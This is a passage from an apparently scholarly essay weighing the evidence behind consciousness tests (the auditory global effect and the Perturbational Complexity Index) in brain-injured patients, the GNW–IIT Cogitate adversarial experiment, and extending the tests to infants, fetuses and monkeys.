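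But the stricter procedure also removes much of the evidence in the test's favour. When King and colleagues applied it to their patients, the scores for the global effect no longer differed between UWS, MCS and conscious patients. They attribute this to having only half as many trials for training, which is plausible. It still means that the 14, 31 and 52 per cent come from an analysis open to the same objection as the one used in coma. (The local effect was about equally common in all three groups of patients, so an automatic response to changed tones may not explain why their pass rates differed.)

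Researchers can use GNW to specify in advance what would count against the test. Since the theory links conscious access to a late response, an early difference in a patient in coma would not count against the test, but a late difference that appears whichever way the sequence ends would. If defenders of the test then found another reason to discount that result, it would be hard to see what could ever show that the test is wrong.

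*Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma* (Pelentritou, Cataldi and colleagues, 2024) is a plan for a new study, and three of the original coma researchers are among its authors. It is a registered report, which means a journal reviews the methods before the results are known. This makes it harder for either side to choose an analysis that favours its own view, but the study can settle the dispute only if both sides accept the analysis beforehand.

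### A fixed cut-off for PCI

The 20 patients in the 2013 study were too few to establish how high PCI must be for a doctor to consider a patient conscious. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set a cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. This benchmark group consisted of healthy volunteers and people with brain injuries who could communicate. The recordings of consciousness came from people who were awake, or who later reported experiences from dreaming or ketamine. The recordings of unconsciousness came from people who reported no experiences after sleep or anaesthesia.

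The researchers stimulated several places on the cortex and used each person's highest PCI, so that a patient's result would not depend on one pulse over damaged tissue. A cut-off of 0.31 separated recordings of conscious people from recordings of unconscious people without error.

They then applied the cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in MCS, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent. The 43 patients with UWS fell into three groups: 13 had no significant response to the pulse anywhere, 21 had a response of low complexity, and nine scored above the cut-off.

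If we again treat MCS as conscious and UWS as unconscious, a high PCI multiplies the odds that a patient is conscious by 4.5, and a low PCI multiplies them by 0.07. The figures for the global effect in 2013 were 2.2 for a pass and 0.80 for a failure. The tests therefore differ most in how much a failure lowers the odds. If a patient has a 0.3 probability of being conscious, failing to show a global effect lowers it to 0.26, whereas a low PCI lowers it to 0.03.

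PCI isn't reliable in patients without a response, so it may be better to say that the test gave no result for the 13 such patients here than that they failed. If we leave them out, a pass multiplies the odds by 3.2, and a failure still multiplies the odds by less than 0.08.

*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes a smaller study that applied the same cut-off to new patients and found a sensitivity of 92 per cent in MCS. This is useful confirmation because the researchers could not have adjusted the cut-off to suit their own patients. PCI did not differ significantly between patients in MCS who followed commands or used language (MCS plus) and those who did not (MCS minus). The global effect appears to depend more on these abilities. In the 2013 study, the program's scores for the global effect were higher in MCS plus than in UWS, but not higher in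 MCS minus than in UWS.

PCI can also disagree with an ordinary EEG. In Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, PCI was high in every patient in MCS, including some with the slow brain rhythms that usually go with severe impairment. But PCI doesn't always agree with the bedside diagnosis. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes a patient whose PCI was 0.28, although the bedside examination indicated MCS. After a course of magnetic stimulation, the patient's PCI was 0.37 and the bedside score had also improved. One case cannot show whether the treatment caused the change, but it suggests that a value just under the cut-off shouldn't settle a diagnosis.

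### Patients with UWS and a high PCI

The nine patients with UWS who scored above the cut-off raise the same question as the 14 per cent who showed a global effect. Casarotto and colleagues think these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour.

The claim that PCI detects a "capacity" for consciousness is weaker than it may sound, because a patient's brain could be capable of supporting experience while the patient is unconscious. If PCI detects only this capacity, a high PCI in an unconscious patient is not an error, and it becomes hard to say what would count as one. A doctor deciding whether to give pain relief needs to know whether her patient can feel pain now.

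A better argument for taking the nine patients seriously is that nobody in the benchmark group had a high PCI while unconscious. But the unconscious people in that group were all asleep or anaesthetised, with brains that could wake up. The researchers couldn't include people unconscious from a severe brain injury, since there is no way to confirm that such a person is unconscious. PCI's perfect specificity was therefore shown only for sleep and anaesthesia, and applying it to UWS is an extrapolation.

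*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain of unresponsive wakefulness syndrome patients* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to think the extrapolation is sound. The researchers applied pulses to 16 patients with UWS, 20 healthy people who were awake and eight who were asleep. Neurons in the cortex briefly fell silent after responding to the pulse in the patients and the sleepers, but never in the healthy people who were awake. The silence interrupted the chain of causes and effects that the pulse had started, so a complex response could not develop.

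If PCI is low in UWS for the same reason as in dreamless sleep, using the same cut-off for both is less risky. The silent neurons are also not dead, which suggests that some patients could improve. But the finding is mainly about low values, so it gives us a reason to believe that patients with simple responses are unconscious, and only indirectly supports the view that the nine with complex responses are conscious. The silences also occur near the injury in patients who are awake and talking, so a sleep-like response at one place does not show that the whole brain is in that state.

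### Comparing and combining tests

Researchers have mostly studied the two tests in different groups of patients, so we can't tell how often the tests would agree about the same person. The pass rates imply that they would often disagree in MCS, where almost everyone has a high PCI but only 14 to 31 per cent show a global effect. This would make sense if most of these patients are conscious but cannot follow the tones. But if Perez and colleagues are right that MCS includes many unconscious patients, PCI's sensitivity of 94.7 per cent would suggest that it passes some patients who are not conscious. Researchers working on the two tests therefore rely on different views of MCS when they use it to check them.

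*Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* comes closest to a direct comparison. Its researchers played patients streams of sound whose statistical properties changed, then analysed both the complexity of the brain's responses and their averaged waves. Complexity predicted the patient's diagnosis considerably better than the averaged waves, and combining the two worked best. This favours measuring complexity, but the test was neither the global effect nor PCI as defined here, since sounds triggered the responses instead of magnetic pulses.

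Sitt, King and colleagues (2014) made a much broader comparison in *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness*, calculating many EEG measures for 181 recordings made during the five-tone procedure. The measures that most reliably distinguished between diagnoses were the strength of slow rhythms, the complexity of the signal, and the amount of information shared between distant electrodes. Several defenders of GNW took part in the study, yet one of the most successful measures was complexity, which people usually associate with IIT. Information shared over long distances fits both theories. So the ranking of the measures is little help in deciding which theory is true.

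In *Multidimensional cognitive evaluation of patients with disorders of consciousness using EEG*, Sergent, Faugeras and colleagues (2017) argue that no single EEG marker is both specific and sensitive enough. They looked for eight markers in one 90-minute session, including responses to the patient's own name and signs of attention to one side. In the 13 patients they could analyse, high-level responses in at least one of three areas distinguished patients in a minimally conscious state from those with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, while low-level responses did not.

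Combining tests makes false positives more likely when one pass out of several is enough. Sergent and colleagues accepted an effect if noise alone would produce one at least as large no more than 7.5 per cent of the time. With three independent chances to pass, noise alone would produce at least one pass in about 21 per cent of patients. Researchers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each marker, but they will then miss more conscious patients.

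The same problem affects clinical advice. The *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma and other disorders of consciousness* (Kondziella, Bender and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining bedside examination, EEG methods and brain imaging, and classifying a patient by the highest level of consciousness that any of them reveals. This policy is cautious if the worst mistake is to treat a conscious person as unconscious, but it doesn't weigh the evidence neutrally, because one false pass outweighs any number of correct failures. If every pass by a patient with UWS were an error, and errors on the two tests were independent, about 32 per cent of unconscious patients would pass the global effect test, PCI or both.

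Practical limits also affect which test a hospital can use. Most hospitals already have the equipment for an EEG with sounds, although researchers in the 2012 and 2021 studies had to discard about a third of their recordings. PCI also needs a magnetic stimulator and people trained to use it. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* notes that simpler EEG methods are less sensitive in MCS, but experts recommend them for a first screening because they are widely available.

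### Practical success and theory

Negro and Mudrik argue that PCI now owes its validity mainly to practical success, and they cite its outstanding performance in predicting recovery. The benchmark group is better evidence for their view, since even the automatic response to a changed tone helps predict who will wake from coma. People in the benchmark group could report their experiences, so nobody needed IIT to decide who was conscious, and the cut-off set with this group then worked in patients outside it.

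For a patient in MCS, or one with UWS and a low PCI, this record is probably enough. Someone who thinks IIT is false has little reason to interpret these results differently. This is not so for patients with UWS and a high PCI. Suppose such a patient had a 0.3 probability of being conscious before the test. If 2 per cent of unconscious patients have a high PCI, which is compatible with the benchmark results, the probability rises to 0.95. If all nine high values in UWS were errors, the rate is 21 per cent and the probability rises to only 0.66.

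We can't tell from PCI's practical record which of these figures is closer to the truth, because that depends on whether results from sleeping and anaesthetised brains apply to injured ones. A theory could help to answer this, but it need not be the whole of IIT. A doctor might think, for example, that consciousness requires areas of the cortex to keep influencing one another, and that a high PCI shows that they do. This view is enough to favour the higher probability, and she could hold it while rejecting IIT's axioms and its account of Φ.

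## How well supported the two theories are

Whether GNW or IIT can help interpret a pass by a patient with UWS depends on how well each theory has done in direct tests.

Many published experiments are weak tests of theories of consciousness. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 literature review by Yaron and colleagues, who could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7 per cent tested more than one. If researchers choose methods that tend to favour their own theory, a favourable result is nearly as likely when the theory is false as when it is true, so it should raise our confidence in the theory very little.

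### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers set up adversarial collaborations to avoid this problem. Supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on what each theory predicts and which results would count against it, and people committed to neither theory collect and analyse the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, including Dehaene and Tononi, describe such an agreement between supporters of GNW and IIT in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

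The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. In each block they had to spot two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, so half of the pictures came from categories that were irrelevant to the task. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI and recorded 102 with MEG. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. The researchers refined their analyses on a third of the usable fMRI and MEG recordings and reported results from the rest.

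Every picture was easy to see. This made it harder to blame a failed prediction on a weak signal, but it also meant that the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNW's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mostly at the back of the cortex, with the prefrontal cortex adding nothing | In the prefrontal cortex as well | IIT's prediction held. GNW's held for the category of the picture but largely failed for its orientation |
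| How does activity change over time? | It continues at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears | IIT passed. GNW failed, because nothing ignited when the picture disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early and specialised visual areas, for as long as the picture is visible | Specialised visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Both failed on the agreed measure. A measure added later favoured GNW |

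For the question about location, the researchers trained a computer program to identify pictures from brain activity. It distinguished faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent of the time using prefrontal electrodes. It could also identify which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal electrodes or prefrontal fMRI. With prefrontal MEG it was right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and some of that signal may have leaked from further back. This was a weaker test of IIT, because both sides had agreed that the prediction was not critical for it.

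The timing result was the most serious for GNW. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the pattern GNW predicted, with one response when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The same analysis found this pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so the analysis could detect it. IIT passed by the agreed criteria, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second.

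IIT's most serious failure concerned synchrony. Its supporters had predicted sustained synchrony in fast rhythms, but Ferrante and colleagues, using the agreed measure, found only brief synchrony in slower rhythms. They did not declare either theory the winner.

### How the two camps answered

In a reply published with the study, IIT's supporters counted two of their three predictions as confirmed. They attributed the third result partly to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This is a fair point, which Ferrante and colleagues also make. The supporters added that the synchrony might occur in slower rhythms than they had predicted. That may be true, but they suggested it after seeing the results, so testing it requires a new experiment.

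GNW's supporters replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* (Naccache, Sergent and colleagues, 2025). They emphasise that visible pictures ignited the prefrontal cortex at the predicted time, even when the pictures were irrelevant to the task. They also argue that the study could not test GNW's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

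They now explain the missing response when pictures disappeared by saying that the workspace should ignite only if the person is aware of the disappearance. Someone searching for a particular face might well not notice when an irrelevant letter vanishes. But the theory's representatives had accepted the original prediction, and a surprise memory test suggests that participants were aware of the pictures for as long as the pictures were on the screen. In an independent study, *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023), Vishne, Gerber and colleagues found the same pattern of lasting activity in visual areas and a prefrontal response when a picture appeared but not when it disappeared.

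Vishne and colleagues add that lasting activity at the back of the cortex and brief activity at the front are compatible and may correspond to different components of experience. If so, even if IIT had passed every test about the back of the cortex, that would not have been a reason to reject GNW.

A later collaboration may separate the theories better by interfering with the brain. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to record individual neurons in macaques and mice while disrupting the prefrontal cortex, with electrical stimulation in macaques and light in mice. For GNW to pass, the disruption must change how accurately researchers can identify a stimulus from activity in the parietal cortex. For IIT to pass, researchers must still be able to identify the stimulus better than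 chance from activity in parietal or sensory areas. Both theories would pass if accuracy in the parietal cortex fell but stayed above chance. The protocol also classes ignition when a stimulus disappears as only a "weak theoretical commitment" of GNW, so a second failure of that prediction would count for less than the first.

### Consequences for the global effect test

The missing response bears on the claim that noticing something ignites the workspace. If participants consciously registered the blank screen without ignition, a patient could also notice a rare sequence of tones without ignition, and would then be likely to fail the test while conscious. If they didn't register the blank screen, the claim is unaffected. The result therefore makes a failure slightly weaker evidence of unconsciousness. It gives no new reason to distrust a pass, and no information about how often unconscious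 patients pass, because every participant was awake and every picture was visible.

The missing information about orientation has a similar effect. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may handle only some conscious contents, such as categories and abstract concepts. The rarity of a sequence of tones is fairly abstract, so the test may use the kind of content for which GNW works best. But the test would then miss a patient who has only other kinds of experience.

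Another difficulty is that the test assumes the brain needs consciousness to hold a sequence in mind for several seconds, but GNW's supporters predicted a form of unconscious storage in the Cogitate experiment. They expected that after the first ignition, the brain would store the picture in a silent, unconscious form until the picture disappeared. If the brain can do this, it may also store recent sequences of tones unconsciously, and perhaps detect a rare one without keeping the pattern consciously in mind.

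In the protocol by Gibbons and colleagues, GNW instead predicts that the workspace actively maintains a stimulus for as long as the subject is conscious of it. This prediction fits the assumption behind the test better but the Cogitate recordings worse. In those recordings, information about the category of a picture lasted only a few tenths of a second in the prefrontal cortex, even when the picture stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. The memory test counts against one possible defense of GNW, that participants soon stopped being conscious of irrelevant pictures.

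The Cogitate experiment also does not directly support the later steps from ignition to a P3b and from a P3b to a pass. The prefrontal responses came from fast activity that electrodes recorded inside the brain, and earlier experiments had found no P3b when people saw pictures that were irrelevant to their task. The experiment also did not use sounds. The best evidence for ignition in hearing is still the experiment with faint sounds by Sergent and colleagues, who were the first to test formally for such all-or-nothing responses outside vision.

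### Consequences for PCI

IIT's predictions about the back of the cortex depend on the conjecture that the dense, grid-like connections between neurons there produce a high Φ. The argument for PCI doesn't depend on this conjecture, because a complex response scores high wherever the activity spreads. If researchers discovered that consciousness depends on the front of the cortex, they might want to place the coil differently, but PCI would still have separated wakefulness from dreamless sleep and anaesthesia.

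IIT's successes in the experiment also give little reason to trust PCI, because recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback within sensory areas, makes the same prediction about the back of the cortex. Someone could accept that theory because of these results and have no particular view about responses to magnetic pulses.

The missing synchrony is more relevant, because PCI is meant to detect whether areas of the cortex influence one another. If visual areas did not interact while someone was looking at a face, it would be hard to maintain that consciousness requires integration. But areas can influence one another without synchronizing their fast rhythms. Synchrony is also only a sign that areas may be interacting at that moment, whereas a magnetic pulse tests whether activity in one area can affect others. Researchers have repeatedly observed such effects in awake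 people.

The tests differ in this way because the experiment addressed each theory's account of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly test either theory's mathematical or computational core, and that theorists could keep the core while revising the account of the brain. The global effect test depends on GNW's account of how ignition occurs in the brain, while PCI depends on the much more general idea that consciousness requires integration and differentiation.

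Even when a failed prediction is relevant to a test, it may only slightly lower the probability that a patient who passes is conscious. In the earlier invented example, a doctor with a credence of 0.5 in the theory behind a test gives a patient who passes a 0.61 probability of being conscious. If a failed prediction lowers her credence to 0.4, that probability falls to 0.57.

### Whether IIT is scientific

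In September 2023, a few months after the consortium first presented its results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that described IIT as a leading and well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had tested claims with little logical connection to the theory's core claims. They also objected to some of IIT's implications, such as that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious. In 2025 a group of critics argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*, that nobody could test IIT's core claims even in principle.

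Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* They see the dispute as a clash between trying to explain consciousness through the functions a brain carries out, as their critics do, and starting from experience itself, as IIT does.

The critics are right that passing the Cogitate tests gives little support to the claim that consciousness is identical to a cause-effect structure. But the experiment did not directly test the core of GNW either, so this is not a reason to call IIT in particular unscientific. The label also seems too strong for a theory whose supporters agreed in advance to a prediction that then failed. The critics' claim that IIT's core is untestable is more serious, because if no possible observation bears on the core, no experiment can support it well enough to validate a test for consciousness.

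PCI would lose little support as a result, because it was only loosely connected to the strong version of IIT. The weak version is testable, and someone who agrees with the letter can still accept the PCI results from sleep and anaesthesia.

### Theories tested through reports

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem goes well beyond IIT. Researchers use an experiment's data, o, in two ways. They apply the theory to measurements inside the system to get a set of experiences that the system might be having, pred(o). They also infer the experience it is having, inf(o), from what it says or does. The result counts against the theory if inf(o) is not in pred(o), for example if the theory implies that someone is seeing a cat and she reports seeing a dog.

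If what researchers infer about a system's experience is independent of what a theory predicts, the inside of the system could change while its reports stayed the same. Suppose the theory is right about a person, and her brain is then replaced with a computer that works quite differently but gives the same answers. Researchers who rely on reports must infer the same experience as before. If the theory predicts a different experience for any such replacement, that case falsifies it.

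An earlier criticism of IIT, the unfolding argument, is a special case. Any network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that produces the same outputs. Under IIT, the network with feedback can have a positive Φ, but its counterpart must have a Φ of zero, even though no report could reveal a difference between them.

If the prediction instead depends strictly on the report, the two can never conflict, so no experiment could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think global workspace theory arguably has this dependence, because information in the workspace is available for report.

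One could reply to the argument that we should trust the computer's reports less than the person's. We believe what other people say about their experiences partly because their brains are like ours, so our inferences already depend to some extent on what is inside them. Experiments on humans could therefore still count against a theory. Kleiner and Hoel do not claim that falsification is impossible. They also hold that a strange implication cannot refute a theory without something to compare it with, which weakens the open letter's objection about the grid of logic gates.

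When a patient cannot report, researchers have no report to compare with a theory's prediction. If GNW or IIT were wrong about such patients, test results alone could not reveal it. Occasionally a patient recovers and remembers being tested, like the woman who recalled trying the imagery task, and can give the missing report later. But a patient who remembers nothing may have been unconscious during the test or may have forgotten it.

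### Weighting tests by expert opinion

GNW and IIT also have many rivals. In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, Bayne says that in 2022 he and Anil Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and that in 2024 Robert Kuhn, using looser criteria, counted more than 200. A survey of 166 consciousness researchers, published by Francken and colleagues in 2022, also found considerable disagreement about how to define consciousness and how to study it.

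A doctor who doesn't want to choose a theory could weight each test by the share of experts who support the theory behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent support GNW and 20 per cent support IIT, and that a patient fails the global effect test but has a high PCI. In a simple weighted vote, the failure counts twice as much as the high PCI, so the doctor concludes that the patient is probably unconscious.

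This is a mistake if the error rates from the previous section are roughly right. If we use patients in MCS as the sample of conscious patients, failing to show a global effect multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.80, and a high PCI multiplies them by 4.5. If the tests' errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3.6, which raises a probability of 0.3 to 0.61. The vote goes wrong because the popularity of GNW doesn't show how often conscious patients fail the global effect test, and GNW itself implies that many will.

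A researcher can call a theory promising without thinking it is probably true. This makes it hard to use expert support as a credence in the theory and then calculate how much evidence a result provides, as in the earlier examples, though that would be the better approach. Experts have also read the same literature, in which a study's methods predict its conclusions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. Some may also favour IIT because PCI works so well, and using their support as a further reason to trust PCI would then count the same evidence twice.

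Support for a theory is also a poor guide to support for the specific claims a test relies on. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that an adversarial experiment penalises a class of predictions rather than a single theory, because rival theories often make the same prediction. Similarly, some supporters of GNW accept the assumption behind PCI, so counting only IIT's supporters would give PCI too little weight. Other GNW supporters may doubt that a P3b is a reliable sign of ignition, so counting all GNW supporters would give the global effect test too much weight.

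Surveys could avoid this by asking about the tests directly. For example, researchers could ask experts what share of unconscious patients with brain injuries they expect to show a late global effect, or to have a PCI above 0.31. Experts who disagree about the theories might give similar answers, and a doctor could use those answers to calculate how strongly a pass suggests that a patient is conscious.

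## Infants, animals and artificial systems

Researchers set PCI's cut-off using people who could say whether they had been conscious. They can't do this for newborns, rats or computer programs, because none of them can give a report that nearly everyone would accept. Most of these groups also lack a later outcome to check a test against. Bayne and colleagues think it reasonable to check a patient's result against her recovery, but find it much less clear what the equivalent would be for infants, animals or AI systems. Nearly every healthy newborn will grow into a child who can talk about her experiences, whether or not she was conscious in her first week, so this outcome can't show whether a test result was correct.

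Researchers who test these populations therefore have to rely more on theory, but the theories are least secure here because they come from the study of adult humans. Bayne and colleagues call this the generalisation problem.

### How much of a workspace is enough

Negro and Mudrik describe an objection to GNW by the philosophers Jonathan Birch (2022) and Henry Shevlin (2021). Most studies of GNW test humans, so the workspace they describe is the human one. Another animal might have a network that connects fewer systems, carries less information, or serves systems with simpler abilities. Suppose signals from an insect's eyes and antennae reach a common centre, which passes them on to the systems for flight, feeding and learning. We can't tell from GNW whether this centre is a workspace or only relays signals. De Weerd's proposal to weight several readings of a theory would let someone state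 how uncertain she is about the insect, but she would have to find the weights elsewhere.

IIT seems better placed because its postulates are supposed to apply to any physical system, but its axioms come from people reflecting on human experience. Negro and Mudrik conclude that any test based on IIT must therefore be human-centred too, at least to some extent. For example, if an octopus had a separate stream of experience for each arm, a theory that starts from the unity of our own experience might describe its experience badly.

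A theory could instead be based on evidence from other species. Negro and Mudrik mention dendritic integration theory, which draws on cellular mechanisms in both humans and rodents. But its supporters have to assume that rodents are conscious, so they can't use the theory to show it.

A task that adults can only do consciously may not require consciousness in another kind of brain. This problem matters most for the global effect test, which infers consciousness from success at one task.

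### The global effect in three-month-olds

Basirat, Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz (2014), in *A hierarchy of cortical responses to sequence violations in three-month-old infants*, adapted the procedure for babies. They couldn't ask the babies to count, so they showed them videos of faces speaking the vowels, which babies of this age like to watch. Each sequence had four vowels, such as "a-a-a-i" or "a-a-a-a". In the main part of each block, one kind of sequence made up 75 per cent of the trials and the other kind 25 per cent. The researchers used EEG recordings from 29 babies aged 11 to 15 weeks and rejected those of 20 others, mostly because the babies fussed or moved, or there was too little usable data.

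A changed vowel evoked an early response at about 300 milliseconds. Rare sequences also evoked a slow negative wave over the front of the head, between 900 and 1,200 milliseconds after the last vowel. The wave appeared even when the rare sequence was "a-a-a-a", in which no vowel changes. So the babies' brains had kept some record of earlier sequences.

That record may have been simple. Two rare sequences never came in a row, and the researchers left out of their analysis the frequent sequence that followed each rare one. So every rare sequence they analyzed differed from the one before it, and every frequent sequence matched the one before it. A baby who remembered only the previous sequence could have produced the same result without knowing which kind was common.

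Basirat and colleagues suggest that three-month-old infants may already have an elementary form of conscious processing, but they call any such conclusion speculative. They acknowledge that infants might extract rules unconsciously and need consciousness to do so only when they are older.

### Whether the infant wave is the predicted sign

Unlike the adult P3b, the infant wave is negative, appears over the front of the head and comes about three times as late. So if GNW predicts a P3b specifically, the infants' responses don't match its prediction.

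Basirat and colleagues have reasons for treating the two waves as counterparts. They cite an earlier study in which a similar late wave followed an unexpected sound in awake babies but not in sleeping ones. In another experiment, babies' late response to visible faces closely paralleled the adult response. Long-range connections in a young brain are also immature and slow, so we should expect ignition to take longer. The late activity seemed to come from a network that included the left frontal cortex, although estimates of where activity originates are rough in babies.

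The change from positive to negative is harder to assess. Defenders of GNW attribute the adult wave's positive voltage to the inhibition of most workspace neurons. Psyche's *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?* describes how the effects of GABA, the chemical that normally inhibits neurons, change during the first year of life. Someone could use this to explain why a young infant's wave might have a different sign. But if GNW is compatible with a positive or a negative wave, at 300 or at 900 milliseconds, then finding one of these waves gives the theory little support.

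Negro and Mudrik combine analogy with explanation in a method they call analogical abduction, which suggests a better way to compare the two waves. It requires the relevant features of the two cases to correspond and to be related to each other in the same way. Adults and babies both show an early response to a changed sound and a later, more frontal response to a rare sequence, so the stages come in the same order even though their times and voltages differ.

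It is harder to show that the late stage is linked to consciousness in babies. We connect it with consciousness in adults partly because it disappears under anaesthesia and in sleep, and because people who show it can usually report the pattern. The comparison would be much stronger if researchers showed that babies' response to rare sequences depends on their state in the same way. Negro and Mudrik also acknowledge that nobody has settled how similar two cases must be for such a comparison to work.

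### Newborns

Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns*, looked for the global effect in babies between 13 and 59 days old. They played sequences of four tones and had usable recordings from 20 babies. The babies responded clearly to a changed tone after 200 to 400 milliseconds. The researchers found no global effect between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, where they had planned to look for it.

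They then searched the whole response in the 15 babies who had heard both kinds of block, and found that responses to rare and frequent sequences differed between 720 and 745 milliseconds. To test whether this difference depended on how alert the babies were, they used heartbeat variability, which is lower in quiet sleep. The five babies with the most variable heartbeats showed a large difference in this window, and the five with the least variable showed none.

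This result is promising, but it is weak evidence. The window lasted only 25 milliseconds, and the researchers chose it because the recordings already differed there, which probably exaggerates the size of the difference. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and they said the exploratory analysis was meant to generate ideas. Across all 20 babies, heartbeat correlated significantly with the global effect in one kind of block (a correlation of 0.55) but not in the other (0.32).

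The heartbeat measure also can't distinguish a baby who is awake from one in active sleep, the infant form of REM sleep. Adults in REM sleep don't show a global effect. If sleeping newborns do, either their sleep is very different from adult sleep or their response has a different cause.

A doctor would also have difficulty testing a particular baby, because both studies averaged over groups and we don't know what share of healthy babies would pass. That share could be low even if all of them were conscious, since recordings take half an hour for many attentive adults, and babies fall asleep or cry.

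### Before birth

In *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth* (2021), Moser, Schleger and colleagues applied the same approach to 56 healthy fetuses between the 25th and 40th weeks of pregnancy, using MEG sensors outside the mother's body to detect the magnetic fields of the fetal brain. In *Not with a “zap” but with a “beep”* (2023), Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues say that work with this procedure suggests that newborns and fetuses at 35 weeks are conscious.

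Fetal anatomy gives a rough earliest date for a global workspace. According to *Evaluating Complexity of Fetal MEG Signals*, connections between the thalamus and the cortex let a fetus process sensations in the cortex from about week 24, and the long-range neurons that matter for GNW develop around week 26. Frohlich and colleagues also suggest that consciousness may emerge after the networks linking thalamus and cortex form, which they date to 26 weeks. A defender of GNW still can't say when the workspace starts to work, because the theory doesn't specify how many of these connections a workspace needs.

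Fetuses learn from sounds. *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* describes a study in which researchers repeatedly exposed some fetuses to the sound "ma". At 32 and 36 weeks, these fetuses stretched their mouths, a movement needed to make that sound, more often than fetuses who had not heard it. The article treats learning and memory as first steps towards conscious reactions. But if a fetus can learn a sound unconsciously, it might also learn a short sequence of tones unconsciously. To use the global effect as evidence of consciousness, we need a reason to think that learning the sequence requires consciousness, and the reason we have comes from studies of adults.

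Frohlich and colleagues recommend developing a second kind of test, a sensory version of PCI that measures the complexity of the brain's response to a stimulus such as a beep. Researchers could record this response with EEG, MEG or fMRI. The existing index requires a magnetic pulse to the brain, which would be inappropriate for a fetus.

If a sound replaced the magnetic pulse, the stimulus would no longer reach the cortex directly, so a simple response might mean only that little of the signal got there. The cut-off of 0.31 also wouldn't apply, because it was set for magnetic pulses and mature brains. Researchers could set a new one only if they knew, or assumed, which babies or fetuses were conscious.

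The proposal would still be useful alongside the global effect, because a baby wouldn't have to learn a pattern to produce a complex response. If complexity rose at about the same age as the global effect appeared, and both fell in quiet sleep, it would be harder to attribute the results to a peculiarity of one test. Hearing problems would affect both, though, so the two measures would be less independent than the two tests are in adults.

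All of this assumes that there is a definite answer to whether a given fetus is conscious. Negro and Mudrik point out that consciousness may be indeterminate in some systems, just as there may be no exact moment when a child becomes tall. If so, no test could identify the week in which consciousness begins.

### Monkeys

Monkeys are a useful intermediate case because they can't describe their experience, but few people doubt that they are conscious when awake and much less so, or not at all, under deep anaesthesia. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022) reports an experiment in which anaesthetised monkeys heard the five-tone sequences while researchers scanned their brains with fMRI. Each run of 24 sequences began with four that established the pattern, followed by 16 frequent and four rare ones. The researchers played the sounds with and without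 electrical stimulation of the central thalamus, and compared the scans with earlier ones from awake monkeys.

Researchers concluded that stimulation restored signatures of consciousness in anaesthetised monkeys. The monkeys received the anaesthetic both with and without stimulation, so the drug alone can't explain a difference between the two conditions. But fMRI is too slow to show when a response begins, so the experiment can't establish whether monkeys have anything like a P3b.

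Researchers could learn more by also varying what an awake animal perceives. Negro and Mudrik describe a test in which a cue signals that a reward will appear in a different place. An animal passes if it learns to respond faster after a clearly visible cue but not after one too faint or brief to see consciously. If a late brain response accompanied only the clearly visible cue, we would have some reason to link that response to conscious access in that species without assuming that it must resemble the human P3b.

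EEG responses are harder to interpret when the animal is both immature and of another species. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* of pregnant livestock, a report on cattle, pigs, sheep, goats and horses, discusses late EEG responses. In humans, researchers have linked conscious processing with activity from about 100 milliseconds after a touch. Livestock fetuses also have late responses, but the report finds it uncertain whether these are linked with conscious processing too.

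### Complex responses in rats and isolated tissue

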